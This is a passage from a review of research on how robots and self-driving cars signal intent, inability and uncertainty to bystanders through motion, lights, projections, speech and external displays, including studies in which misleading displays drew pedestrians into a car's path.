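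The planner also accounts for objects that block the view. While something hides the robot, its movements can't change what the observer infers, so the planner exaggerates only the visible parts of the path. A delivery robot about to pass behind a parked van would have to show its direction before it disappears.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested a simulated arm online and collected 278 usable responses. People who saw the path planned for their own viewpoint picked the right goal 44% of the time, compared with 20% for those who saw the path that ignored viewpoint. If there were two bottles to choose from, as in the paper's illustrations, both groups did worse than chance. The researchers conclude that arm movement alone may not be enough for some viewpoints, and suggest using the head and torso too.

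A robot's intentions are harder to convey through movement on a street, because several people watch it from different sides. A path that shows a pedestrian in front where the robot is going may mislead a cyclist approaching from the left. The robot can move in the way that is clearest to whoever is closest to its path, but only if its software has detected that person.

### Movement that expresses inability

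When a robot can't do a task, people often can't tell much from its movement. An arm that grips a cup and then stays still might be trying to lift the cup, push it or feel its surface, or it might have crashed. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) describes a way to plan a visible attempt in such cases. The software keeps the hand where it got stuck and looks for the movement that most closely resembles the successful one.

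For a cup that is too heavy, the hand should have moved upwards. It can't, so the planner uses the elbow, shoulder and base to imitate what the hand would have done. For each of these parts, it computes:

match = (distance the part moves) × (distance the hand should have moved) × (cos θ)^*k*

Here θ is the angle between the two movements, and *k* sets how much direction matters compared with size. The planner looks for the movement with the highest total match, minus a penalty for jerky motion. Suppose the elbow can rise 10 centimetres straight up, which scores 10, or move 12 centimetres at an angle of 30 degrees. With *k* = 1, the slanted movement scores higher, at about 12 × 0.87 = 10.4. With *k* = 3, the value in the user studies, it scores 7.8, so the planner chooses the vertical movement. On screen, the arm grips the cup and heaves its elbow upwards, but the cup does not move. A version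 that imitated the joint angles of a successful lift moved the elbow down, which looked nothing like lifting.

Kwon and colleagues refined the motion by testing it with two groups of 60 people. Viewers preferred a fast attempt followed by a slower return, and found three repetitions clearer than one. The main study had 120 online participants and five tasks, including a locked cabinet and a shelf that would not move. It compared the expressive motion with an older method in which the robot repeatedly backs off and returns to the point of failure. With the expressive motion, 95% of participants picked the correct goal, against 60% with the older one. The gain was largest for pushing tasks and small for the cup, since a hand closing round a cup already suggests lifting.

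People found the cause of the failure harder to identify, though the correct cause's average rank among five options improved from 3.02 to 1.98. Kwon and colleagues did not expect viewers to tell whether the cup was too heavy or the robot too weak, and a bystander seldom needs to know. Ruling out a software crash would help her more, and the motion did make people rate the wrong causes as less likely.

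Participants then rated the expressive robot as more trustworthy and a better teammate than the other robot, and were more willing to help it. But both robots had failed at the same task, so the higher trust rating doesn't show that people's trust was better calibrated.

The method covers only tasks in which the hand can't reach its target position. Kwon and colleagues say it can't express failures of perception, which are what stop a delivery robot at a puddle full of leaves. Nothing blocks the robot's wheels, so it has no blocked movement to act out. If it strained forward anyway, pedestrians would probably think it was physically stuck and might push it.

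In *Show Me What You Can Do*, Gao, Yuan and colleagues (2022) used movement to show a permanent limit, how far a robot arm can reach. Their software keeps an estimate of which points on a table a viewer believes the arm can reach. They assumed that a viewer considers a point reachable if the hand has been near it, so the software plans the next demonstration to pass through reachable points that the viewer probably still doubts. In an online study, 202 people watched four demonstrations by each of three simulated robots and marked the points they thought it could reach. People who saw demonstrations planned with the belief estimate were 65% more accurate than those who saw demonstrations planned without it, and 32% more accurate than those who saw the hand visit one point after another.

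Participants then cleared a table with the robot, which could reach only two of the four objects. Those who had seen the belief-based demonstrations did better than those whose demonstrations ignored beliefs, but not clearly better than those who had seen the point-by-point tour. Gao and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.11 between how easy people said it was to judge the robot's reach and how well they judged it. The correlation between people's ratings of whether they could rely on the robot and how well they relied on it in the task was 0.02. This is a good reason to discount the trust ratings in studies that measured nothing else.

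A shopper next to a humanoid also needs to know how far its arm can reach. Underestimating the reach is dangerous for her, whereas a co-worker who underestimates it only has to do some extra work. The demonstrations correct underestimates in particular, but few shoppers will watch four of them before coming near the robot.

### Hesitation and doubt

When two people reach for the same thing, one often hesitates and lets the other go first. In *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts* (2021), Moon and colleagues extracted the characteristic features of these hesitations and built software, the Negotiative Hesitation Generator, that plans similar movements for a robot. They found that these movements could help a person and a robot settle who goes first.

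A pause like this signals that the other person can go first, but it could also mean that the robot's software can't interpret what the camera shows. A pedestrian who reads it as a signal to go may step in front of a robot that hasn't detected her and is about to move again.

Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, tried to make several kinds of doubt distinguishable. They placed a robot's behaviour on two scales from −1 to 1. *Commitment* is how strongly the robot moves towards or away from its goal, and *vigilance* is how much of its movement goes into checking. A robot arm shows commitment by how fast its hand approaches or leaves the target. It shows vigilance mainly by moving around the target at a constant distance, which gives a camera on the wrist a new angle. From these scales they derived four motions, named for how they look, not for any feelings in the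 robot.

| Motion | Commitment | Vigilance | What the arm does | Total time in pauses | Recognised by (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | High | Low | Approaches directly | 1.7 s | 47 |
| Curious | High | High | Approaches, looking from the side on the way | 2.5 s | 29 |
| Hesitant | Middle | Middle | Approaches slowly, backs off 5 cm three times | 8.4 s | 34 |
| Fearful | Low | High | Approaches, backs off once abruptly, shivers | 5.0 s | 38 |

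The 55 participants watched animations online and chose among the four labels plus "none" and "other". For each motion, the intended label was the most common answer, and far more people chose it than the nine or so expected from random choice. But 14 people labeled the hesitant motion fearful, and 13 labeled the curious motion hesitant.

These errors could matter to someone standing nearby. A fearful robot is mostly withdrawing, but a hesitant one may advance again, so a person who mistakes a hesitant robot for a fearful one may think the space in front of it is free. Someone who mistakes a curious robot for a hesitant one may expect it to stop, although it keeps coming.

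The confusion will be hard to reduce by making the motions stronger. In the study's second part, Bector and colleagues changed one feature at a time and asked which version was more intense. Longer pauses, more retreats and a slower approach made the hesitant motion look more hesitant and the fearful motion more fearful. A larger shiver, which only the fearful motion has, produced no clear preference.

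The scales don't depend on having an arm, so designers could try them on other bodies. For example, a car might brake irregularly to show doubt, or a humanoid might crouch when people approach. But Bector and colleagues have tested only one animated arm, and they set every pause and retreat by hand. No software yet converts a robot's actual uncertainty into these motions. Once it does, the motions will be only as accurate as the robot's confidence estimates.

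### From a video to a pavement

The participants in these video studies only had to interpret the movement, and often had plenty of time to do it. Dragan and Srinivasa slowed the videos in their second experiment to 28 seconds. The pedestrian behind the delivery robot has a second or two, and may be looking at her phone. The participants were also in no danger of being hit, so the studies can't show whether she would step back, freeze or walk on.

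Giving people a list of answers makes the task even easier. Bector and colleagues showed all four motions together and offered all four labels, and they acknowledge that people could have assigned some labels by elimination. If all 55 participants had recognised the confident and fearful motions and guessed how to assign the other two labels, about 27 would have been right about each remaining motion. In fact, 29 were right about the curious motion and 34 about the hesitant one. Elimination probably doesn't explain everything, because people had first described each motion in their own words, most often using "confident", "curious", "confused" and "scared". Kwon and colleagues also asked for free descriptions, and people who saw the expressive motion named the goal and the cause correctly more often. Even so, a bystander who can see that a robot is "confused" doesn't know from that whether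 to keep her distance.

Videos are more useful for rejecting robot movements than for approving them. If attentive viewers choosing from a list of answers misread a movement, hurried pedestrians are unlikely to do better, and using it on the street would be hard to justify. If viewers read the movement correctly, researchers still have to test it with a real robot and record where people step.

Expressive movement also takes time. The hesitant arm stood still for 8.4 seconds in total, 6.7 seconds longer than the confident one, accelerated half as fast and retreated three times. Kwon and colleagues' robot repeats its attempt three times, but this wastes little time because the robot can't continue with the task anyway. A robot that is only unsure could have spent that time moving. If it hesitates in 20 encounters a day, the extra pauses delay its deliveries by only a little over two minutes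 in total.

The delay matters more to the people who have to read the signal. A pedestrian walking at a normal pace covers almost 12 metres in 8.4 seconds, so she may have passed the robot before it finishes hesitating. Shorter pauses would suit her better, but viewers judged motions with shorter pauses to be less hesitant. Stopping reduces the danger even if nobody understands it, because a stationary robot won't drive into people. Retreating is riskier on a pavement, because a robot that backs away from a puddle moves towards anyone approaching from behind.

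## Do passers-by understand lights, projections and speech on robots?

A robot can signal with a lamp or loudspeaker without moving, which avoids the delay of a hesitant movement and the risk of backing into someone. But people have to know what the signal means. They can see that a robot is turning right, while a yellow light blinking on its right side could mean several things.

Most research on such signals does not deal with passers-by. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on robots other than self-driving cars, which together described 172 signals. Only 17 papers dealt with bystanders, and the robot moved freely outdoors in only two. Just over half of the signals announced a movement. Another 39 conveyed the robot's state or what it perceived, and most signals of limitation or uncertainty would belong in this group.

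### Lights compared with words

In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), Cohen, Bharath and colleagues showed 210 people online videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, and asked what it would do next. With no signal, people were right about 14% of the time, roughly what they would get by guessing among the six answers. Accuracy rose to 44% when the robot leaned or crouched, 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with text.

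The test favoured text because the robot displayed "TURNING LEFT" and one of the answers was "Turn Left", so people only had to match the two. The researchers also enlarged the display in the videos. On a pavement, people can understand the text only if they are close enough, on the right side of the robot and able to read the language.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Body movement tripled the share of correct answers but lowered confidence from 4.7 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. When two signals contradicted each other, for example when the text indicated a right turn but the body turned left, people were no less confident than with no signal. A robot with a faulty display could therefore mislead people without making them more careful.

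In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) compared a strip of lights on a wheeled robot with a small NAO humanoid that rode on top and spoke, pointed and turned its head. They ran the comparison online and with visitors to a science museum in Munich.

| Message | Light | Understood with light | Understood with NAO |
|---|---|---|---|
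| Wants attention | White, pulsing | 39% | 85% |
| About to turn | Yellow, sweeping sideways | 33% | 77% |
| Error | Red, pulsing | 77% | 91% |

Red did best because people already associate it with faults. The robot used the same red pulse when an obstacle blocked its way, and 77% again chose "error", which the researchers scored as correct. Only 54% chose "error" when NAO pointed at the obstacle and asked people to clear it. But the list of answers didn't include a request for help, so people who understood NAO may have chosen "tried to get attention". People could tell from the red light that something was wrong, but not what they could do about it.

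Overall, people chose the right answer 65% of the time online and 35% in the museum, and the drop was largest for the lights. The robot's physical presence may not explain the whole drop, because the museum visitors were different people from the online viewers and watched in groups of up to 30, from different angles.

Better design can help. *How can simple lights be used in low DOF factory robots*, a research summary, reports that every new set of light signals the researchers tried outperformed the factory default. But *Human-Robot Communication* points out that robots use the same combinations of colour and pattern for different states, and calls for a standard. Without a standard, a pedestrian who has learned one company's lights may misread another's.

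### Learning a turn signal by watching it

People can misread turn signals on a robot, even though drivers and pedestrians see such signals every day. *Passive Demonstrations of Light-Based Robot Signals for Improved Human Interpretability* (Fernandez, John and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot with 13 people. The researchers expected people to understand the signals immediately. Some took the blinking light to show where the robot was going, but others took it as an instruction about which way to go themselves, a mistake that leads them into the robot's path.

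For the main experiment, the researchers built a corridor 17.5 metres long and 1.85 metres wide, and had a person and a robot approach each other from opposite ends. The robot began to blink when the person was 7 metres away and changed lanes at 2.75 metres, which gave someone walking at a normal pace about two seconds to react. For half of the participants, the robot also changed lanes once at the far end of the corridor, long before they met. With the light on, this earlier lane change showed participants what the signal meant without any explanation. The researchers then counted *conflicts*, in which the two blocked each other or the person had to swerve at the last moment.

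| | No earlier demonstration | Earlier demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| No turn signal | 10 of 10 people | 7 of 10 |
| Turn signal | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The light made almost no difference until people had seen it used once. These rates are far higher than in ordinary encounters, because the robot always moved into the lane that people usually chose, and did so as late as possible. The groups were small and came from one university. Still, this is one of the few experiments that recorded where people walked. The effect would not have shown up in the questionnaire alone, since none of its questions showed a significant difference between the groups.

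A pavement robot can give the same demonstration if it changes course in view of people further down the street. This won't work for someone who meets it at a corner or is looking elsewhere. Repeated encounters may help too. In *It's your turn!* (2021), a study in a virtual factory, 20% to 40% of people responded correctly the first time a robot arm stopped and needed something from them, and 70% to 85% did so the second time. But people who saw no signal did about as well as those who saw only a light or only a gesture, so participants may have learned the task rather than the signal.

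### Arrows and circles on the ground

A projector can put a message at the place it concerns, such as an arrow on the floor showing where the robot will drive. With a blinking lamp, according to Pascher and colleagues, people need an extra mental step to connect the signal with a place. *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) summarises earlier comparisons in which projected paths worked better than flashing lights and led to fewer errors than text or a monitor.

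Augmented reality can also draw a robot's route into the scene, but usually only for someone wearing a headset. *Projecting Robot Navigation Paths* (2021) notes that many people can see a projection at once, without special equipment. Headsets may suit warehouse staff, but a pedestrian who meets a robot is unlikely to be wearing one.

In *Unpacking the message*, Lingam, Petermeijer and colleagues (2026) compared a projection with lights and a display on delivery drones. They asked 150 people in the United States to imagine being bystanders in a park and showed them simulated videos of a drone bringing a parcel to someone else. The drone either landed or hovered overhead and lowered the parcel on a cable.

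| Signal | How it worked | What it conveyed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | Lower lamp blinked on the way down, upper lamp on the way up | Direction of movement | Hard to tell which lamp was blinking |
| Display | Animated arrow pointing up or down | Direction of movement, more clearly | With the cable, a down arrow suggested that the drone itself would land |
| Projection | An "H" in a circle on the ground; the "H" blinked for delivery, the circle for take-off | Landing spot and safety zone | Bright daylight and uneven ground |

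The lights, display and projection all made people less uncertain about what the drone was doing, though the lights helped least. The drone never signalled any uncertainty of its own. People liked the projection best. It showed where the parcel would land and how far away to stay, and they could see it without looking up.

The answers about crossing the landing spot are more worrying. Without a signal, most people said they would feel certain enough to cross only after the drone had left. With signals, more people said they would cross earlier. The projection had the largest share who would cross before the parcel came down, and the display had the largest share who would cross during take-off. Lingam and colleagues suspect that some people took the upward arrow as an instruction to walk ahead, like an arrow painted on a road. People in Fernandez and colleagues' pilot made a similar mistake,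 taking a message about the robot as an instruction to themselves.

On one of the questionnaire's measures, a signal scored well if it made people feel certain about approaching the landing spot. The projection scored better than the lights on this measure, so a signal can get a better score by encouraging people to walk under a drone. Lingam and colleagues recommend adding an explicit instruction, such as a projected cross while it is unsafe to approach. They haven't tested the cross, and nobody in the study was near a real drone.

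### The peephole on a university campus

All of these signals show people a message whether or not they want it. In the puddle study, Yu and colleagues hid the message instead, because they thought a spoken request would make passers-by feel obliged to help. When the robot stopped at the puddle, a pair of lenses like binoculars flipped open on its body. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw a short explanation, a request for help and the robot's camera image with the doubtful area coloured in. They could answer aloud. One hidden researcher drove the robot, and another listened and chose replies for the screen, such as "Thank you".

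The team ran the robot for 15.5 hours at three sites. Most people walked past without noticing it, so the team added a small flag that could wave, turn and nod, and later a two-note beep.

| Site | Version | Hours | Times people helped | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement at the edge of campus | Lenses only | 3.5 | 8 | 2.3 |
| Same pavement | With flag | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Main path to public transport | With flag | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6 |
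| Same path | With flag and beep | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Courtyard | With flag | 3.5 | 5 | 1.4 |

By the team's estimates of foot traffic, about 13,000 people passed the robot, so somebody helped about once for every 450 passers-by. The flag made no visible difference. The beep made more people look, including some who had been on their phones, but it didn't clearly lead more people to help.

Many who noticed the signals misunderstood them. Two people thought the flag was a greeting, and three took the beep as a warning not to bump into the robot. Of 21 people who looked and then walked on, nine said they hadn't known the robot needed help. Another nine realised it was in trouble but left it alone, mostly because it belonged to someone else or because they felt unqualified. Some looked around for the person in charge.

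Those who did help usually enjoyed it. Groups laughed when they read that a puddle had stopped the robot, and some cheered it on. In 23 of the 29 cases they told it something like "Yes, it's safe to go". Four people cleared the path and two pushed the robot forward. Ten people said they trusted the robot more afterwards, six reported no real change and one trusted it less.

Four of the people who helped said they did so partly because they thought their answers would train the robot, but a researcher was steering it and it learned nothing. A company whose robots don't learn from such answers would benefit from the same false belief.

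The study can't show whether the signal made anyone safer. The puddle was always safe to cross, so "keep going" was always the right advice. A *failure trial*, in which the robot or its signal is deliberately wrong, could have hidden a deep hole under leaves to test whether people checked before answering. The team also didn't measure whether passers-by gave the robot more room once the lenses opened. Looking through the lenses could add a risk, since people have to put their faces close to a machine that may start moving.

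### When a robot asks for help

Yu and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study by Weiss and colleagues, in which a robot asked pedestrians for directions aloud. Of the roughly 100 people it addressed, 36 finished the conversation and gave directions. In Yu and colleagues' study, only two of the 29 people at the peephole gave up, which they attribute to people having chosen to take part.

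This comparison favours the peephole because almost everyone in the second group had already decided to stop and look. A company that wants its robot moving again would care more about how many people help in total. The spoken request got help from about a third of the people it reached, while the peephole got help once for every 450 people who passed.

Speaking to people directly probably works because they have to answer or visibly walk away, whereas they can ignore a flag without refusing anyone. This is probably also why speech can feel like pressure. In an earlier laboratory study by Yu and colleagues, people found spoken requests from robots impolite. Bystanders have less reason to get involved than someone waiting for a parcel, and even recipients may not want to do much. In *Thumbs up or Pointing?* (2026), recipients who guided an unsure delivery drone with hand gestures preferred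 a basic level of involvement to either none or a lot.

The objection about unpaid work is stronger for a fleet than for a single encounter, which takes a few seconds and which many people enjoy. If each of 1,000 robots asks for help ten times a day and each answer takes ten seconds, the public does about 28 hours of work a day for the company. Yu and colleagues also worry that designs meant to arouse curiosity or sympathy could become manipulative.

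Companies can often turn to their remote operators instead of passers-by. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* reports that people monitoring the delivery robots in Chicago can step in when problems arise. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that passers-by may give bad advice and that someone would have to oversee it, which would use up much of the time saved. Asking strangers makes more sense when the robot needs physical help that no remote operator can give, such as moving a fallen scooter that is in everybody's way.

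### People who miss the signal

Lights, projections, flags and peepholes don't help blind pedestrians, who may not know that a robot is there. The British walking charity Living Streets warns that white canes and guide dogs can't reliably detect delivery robots. In *Micro-Mobility Utility Devices*, the Canadian blindness organisation CNIB opposed letting these robots share pavements with pedestrians. Toronto banned them in December 2021.

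Girma (2020), a deafblind lawyer, describes meeting a delivery robot while walking with her guide dog. The robot stopped about a foot from the dog's nose and stayed there. She had hoped it would recognise a pedestrian and roll away. Stopping is usually the safe choice, but here it left her with an obstacle she could neither see nor hear, and she wouldn't have heard a spoken message either.

Serve Robotics puts a customer service number on its robots in raised lettering and braille. A blind person can use it to complain or get help, but only after finding the robot and touching it. Sound can reach them from further away. Gioino (2026), in *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*, reports that Coco Robotics, which runs about 1,000 delivery robots, has begun sending data on pavement hazards to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. The app speaks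 a warning about 10 metres before the hazard, or roughly seven seconds at walking pace. The announcement's examples include toppled scooters and building works. The app could also announce a robot standing in the way, though only to people who use it.

Speech and beeps don't work for deaf people. Pascher and colleagues describe a guide robot for people with hearing loss, who followed it more successfully when it signalled with head movements than with a flashing strip of lights. However, these people were the robot's users and expected a signal. Movement can also help distracted pedestrians. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a robot used its movement to show on which side it would pass people in a hallway. One version of this movement still improved a measure of how people moved when they were doing a distracting task, even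 though they no longer rated it differently from ordinary motion.

Some people understand well enough what a robot is doing but need it to do something else. Emily Ackerman, who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a road when she found a Starship robot blocking the kerb ramp she needed to reach the pavement. A voice saying "I am waiting" would not have helped her, because she needed the robot to move.

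In September 2025, a Serve delivery robot and a mobility scooter collided in West Hollywood. The rider, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, said the robot kept blocking him, then cut him off and stopped, causing him to hit it, and then backed into him (ABC7, *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter*, 2025). Serve denied that the robot had reversed and said it had stopped after wrongly predicting what he would do, according to the news aggregator Particle News (*Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter*). Chaney told Disability Scoop that the robot's movement "just seemed really intentional" (*A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy*, 2025). A light might have corrected that impression, but he would still have needed room to stop.

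It is unclear how common such encounters are. The official who manages delivery robots in Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 of them, says complaints are infrequent, according to a Next City article carried by WDBO. Complaint counts leave out people who don't know whom to call or who have started to avoid the street. In Chicago, a city councillor refused to let delivery robots expand in his ward after residents and disability advocates raised safety and access concerns (Hoodline, *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt*, 2026). A few weeks later, a Serve robot there drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter (404 Media, *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere*). Serve then changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters, which gives people there more time to react even if they can't see or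 hear a signal.

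## Do external displays on self-driving cars make pedestrians safer?

At a crossing without traffic lights, a pedestrian judges whether a car will stop mostly from its speed, its distance and whether it is slowing down. If she is still unsure, she may look at the driver, who can nod or wave. A robotaxi has no driver, so car makers and researchers have proposed replacing these gestures with an *external display*: a light, screen, projection or sound on the outside of the vehicle for communicating with other road users. Researchers call it an eHMI (external human-machine interface). Most of these displays are intent signals, usually indicating that the car is about to give way.

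Researchers disagree about how much pedestrians lose when a car has no driver. *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites some studies of ordinary traffic in which eye contact with drivers seemed to matter and others in which it was largely absent. A better argument for displays is that pedestrians can't always tell why a car is slowing down. *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) points out that a car that begins to brake may be giving way, approaching cautiously or reacting to something uncertain. If the pedestrian waits for the car to stop and the car waits for her to cross, neither moves.

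### "I am stopping" and "cross now"

Prototypes fall into a few main types. The projection and the face below come from two concept cars described in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019).

| Design | Example | What it conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Light band | Band around the car that pulses | The car is giving way |
| Text | "Braking" or "Walk" | What the car is doing, or what the pedestrian should do |
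| Icon | Green walking person or yellow hand on the grille | Cross, or wait |
| Projection | Zebra crossing that the Mercedes F 015 projects onto the road | Cross here |
| Face | Smile on the grille of Semcon's Smiling Car | The car is giving way |

The message "I am stopping" is true as long as the car stops, and it leaves the pedestrian to decide whether to cross. Telling her to "cross now" is right only if the whole road is safe, which the car can't guarantee because a motorcyclist may be about to overtake it. Large and colleagues report a general consensus that self-driving cars should avoid instructions. The British Highway Code also tells human drivers not to wave or flash their lights to invite pedestrians across.

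People act faster on instructions than on descriptions of what the car is doing, which makes instructions tempting for designers. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of text in virtual reality. When only the cars in the nearer lane had displays, people waited an average of 7.6 seconds before crossing if the text was an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop") and 8.9 seconds if it described the car ("Braking" or "Driving"). They also rated the instructions as more useful and satisfying.

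Careful wording doesn't remove the problem entirely. Some people who saw a delivery drone's upward arrow apparently took it as an instruction to walk ahead, and pedestrians may likewise take a pulsing light on a car as permission to cross.

### Quicker decisions and more comfort

Most experiments find that people like the displays. In *eHMI for All*, 40 people played a pedestrian, a driver and a cyclist in virtual reality. A cyan light band around the self-driving car pulsed when the car gave way. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated their safety at 1.62 on average with the band and 0.64 without it. Their trust rose from 2.97 to 3.72 out of 5, and they found the encounters less mentally demanding. *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* also reports that displays made pedestrians feel more secure and less uncertain, and that a humanlike design increased trust more than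 one based on conventional road signs.

The effect on behaviour was less uniform.

| Role | Situation | Effect of the display on time before entering the road or junction |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Crossing a two-lane road | No clear effect |
| Driver | Turning left at a junction where every vehicle has to wait for another | 1.3 seconds quicker |
| Cyclist | Riding straight on while self-driving cars turn across the cycle path | 1.4 seconds slower |

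German priority rules left the drivers in a deadlock, a situation where a display ought to help. The cyclists may have slowed down beside the turning car because they were watching the light or waiting for it to blink, and their times don't show whether they were being cautious or were confused. Colley and colleagues conclude that a single design can serve all three groups. The ratings support this conclusion more strongly than the behaviour does.

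The experiment is also weak evidence about people who have never seen such a light. Colley and colleagues wanted to test whether its meaning was obvious, but participants had already read that the light would blink when the car was going to let them cross. The car also let them cross every time the light blinked, so nobody could be harmed by trusting it.

Some participants complained that the light came on too late to help. Colley and colleagues recommend an earlier signal, three to five seconds before the car arrives. At 48 km/h, the car would then be 40 to 67 metres away and might not have started to brake. The pedestrian would have more time but could not yet confirm the message from the car's movement.

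### A hidden driver in Nottingham

Simulators can't show whether people notice a display on an ordinary day, so researchers use hidden-driver studies, a type of Wizard of Oz study in which a person disguised as a car seat drives a car that appears driverless. Large and colleagues ran one on the University of Nottingham campus with a Nissan Leaf. The driver wore a costume made from cardboard and seat fabric, with a slot to see through. A second researcher sat in the back, posing as a passenger, and switched the displays by hand.

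The car drove a fixed loop on three days, past three zebra crossings and one unmarked spot where people often crossed. It gave way to everyone who wanted to cross. The team compared three displays with no display at all:

- a face on the bonnet whose eyes looked towards the waiting pedestrian, followed by a smile and a speech bubble reading "I am giving way"
- a picture of a car with the words "giving way", plus a moving light above the windscreen
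- the moving light alone, which acted as an abstract eye that narrowed and blinked at the pedestrian

Large and colleagues analysed video of 520 pedestrians and received 64 survey responses. Of those who responded, 33 believed the car was driving itself and 20 weren't sure.

The displays made little difference to whether people crossed. Only four pedestrians in the video crossed behind the car, three of them when it showed the face and one when it showed nothing. In every condition, more than 80% kept walking at the same speed. Of the 43 respondents who had been waiting to cross, 17 had noticed the display before they decided and only 10 said it influenced them. When asked what information mattered most, 25 people named the car's speed, 18 its distance and 10 the display.

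People who saw the face took longer to cross than those who saw no display (8.5 seconds compared with 7.6) and looked at the car for longer at a time (2.9 seconds compared with 1.9). Large and colleagues attribute this to curiosity, since the face also had the best ratings for clarity and trust. But a pedestrian who spends longer in the road looking at one car has less attention for the others. The abstract eye had a different problem, as 15 of the 18 people who rated it found it unclear.

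Pedestrians may still need displays in some situations. Three of the four crossing points were zebra crossings, where people expect cars to stop, and the driver braked gently and gave way every time. *eHMI*, a review of external displays, describes pedestrians who felt safe near automated shuttle buses on a Dutch campus but didn't trust them enough to cross in front of one away from a marked crossing. Most people who answered the Nottingham survey were young, and answering was voluntary. Many of them wanted future self-driving cars to use gestures, lights or sounds, even though they had just crossed without relying on any.

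Large and colleagues report that pedestrians in earlier hidden-driver studies reacted in more varied ways. Some had trouble interpreting the car or crossed behind it, and others played with it to test its sensors. A display that reliably announces that the car will stop could make such games easier.

### When the display is wrong

The best evidence of danger comes from an experiment with failure trials, reported in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020). Sixty people aged 18 to 35 each completed 50 crossings of a projected street, walking freely in a room nine metres long. A simulated car came round a corner at 48 km/h towards a single-lane road about four metres wide.

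The car yielded in two thirds of the ordinary trials, and in three quarters of those, a bright white band around it began to pulse. In the other third of the ordinary trials, the car drove on with the band dark. According to the consent form, a lit band meant the car was yielding, and a car with a dark band might or might not stop.

For half of the participants, the band lit up one second before the car began to brake, and for the others, one second after. Both groups stepped into the road earlier when the band lit up than when the car stopped without it, and the group with the early signal stepped out earliest. Both groups also reported more trust and less risk when the band lit up.

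After 36 ordinary trials, including 18 in which the band correctly signaled a stop, the band lit up but the car drove on at full speed. A second failure came after another 12 ordinary trials. The table shows how many people were in the road when the car passed.

| | Band usually lit before braking (28 people) | Band usually lit after braking began (25 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | 10 (36%) | 9 (36%) |
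| Second failure | 0 | 5 (20%) |

In all, 19 of 53 people were in the road at the first failure (35%, according to the paper's abstract). The researchers had excluded seven other participants who often walked in front of cars that didn't stop, because they considered this behavior unrealistic. They report broadly the same results with everyone included.

The band caused most of these mistakes. Before the first failure, the same 53 people had each met 12 cars that drove on with the band dark, and they were in the road in 4 of these 636 encounters, or 0.6%. By these figures, if the band wrongly lit up for one in every 56 cars that weren't going to stop, the number of people in those cars' path would double. These rates come from a simulator, and people have more to fear on a real street, but they show that a small error rate could cancel out a display's benefits.

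Participants had little time to correct a mistake. In both failures the band came on when the car was 38 metres away, 2.8 seconds before it arrived. Someone who set off from the kerb at once, at a normal walking pace, would need about three seconds to cross the lane. Some participants saw that the car wasn't slowing and stepped back, but others had gone too far to do the same.

Kaleefathullah and colleagues expected the early signal to be more dangerous, because people would get used to acting before the car had visibly slowed. They found no sign of this at the first failure, and the early group did better at the second. They suggest that people in the early group had learned to wait a moment and check the car's movement, while the late group had too little time to check and still benefit from the signal. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and it is based on five people.

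A smaller experiment seems at first to contradict these findings. Holländer and colleagues put 18 people in virtual-reality headsets for 12 trials each and explained what the green person and the yellow hand meant. Nine of them saw the wrong icon once, in the ninth trial, when the car either showed the green person and drove on or showed the yellow hand and stopped. All nine waited.

The two versions alternated between participants, so only four or five people faced the dangerous one. If each had a 36% chance of stepping out, there would still be an 11% to 17% chance that all of them stayed on the kerb. These participants also had more time to notice the problem, since the car was travelling at 30 km/h, and some worried about walking into a real wall. The experiment therefore can't show that wrong displays are harmless. The people who waited in front of a stationary car because it showed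 a yellow hand are evidence that pedestrians can follow a display even when it contradicts what the car is visibly doing.

Trust fell sharply after the failures in both experiments. In Holländer and colleagues' study, average ratings of safety, trust and confidence were back up in the next trial. In the larger study, the early group's trust recovered quickly but remained somewhat lower than before the failure. Holländer and colleagues concluded that a single malfunction severely affects how safe people feel. The drop in the ninth trial supports this, but their comparison of the two groups' ratings over all 12 trials doesn't, because the group that saw the malfunction gave higher ratings overall, for instance 4.31 against 3.88 for safety.

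*The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* distinguishes overtrust, an attitude, from overreliance, the behaviour it can lead to. At the second failure in the larger study, the two groups differed in behaviour but not significantly in trust ratings.

### Several cars and several people

A display can also mislead people when nothing has malfunctioned. Suppose a car lights its band because it is about to stop for someone at a zebra crossing 20 metres further on. A pedestrian closer to the car sees the same light and steps out. Kaleefathullah and colleagues give this as a realistic cause of the failure they staged. They recommend teaching pedestrians that a display may be meant for somebody else, but even pedestrians who know this can't always tell whom the car is stopping for.

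The face in Nottingham partly dealt with this by looking towards the side of the road where someone was waiting. When people were waiting on both sides, it looked towards each side in turn. Its gaze shows which pavement the message is for, but two people standing next to each other still can't tell which of them it is for. A mark projected on the road in front of the car could show where it will stop, which would be true for everyone who sees it.

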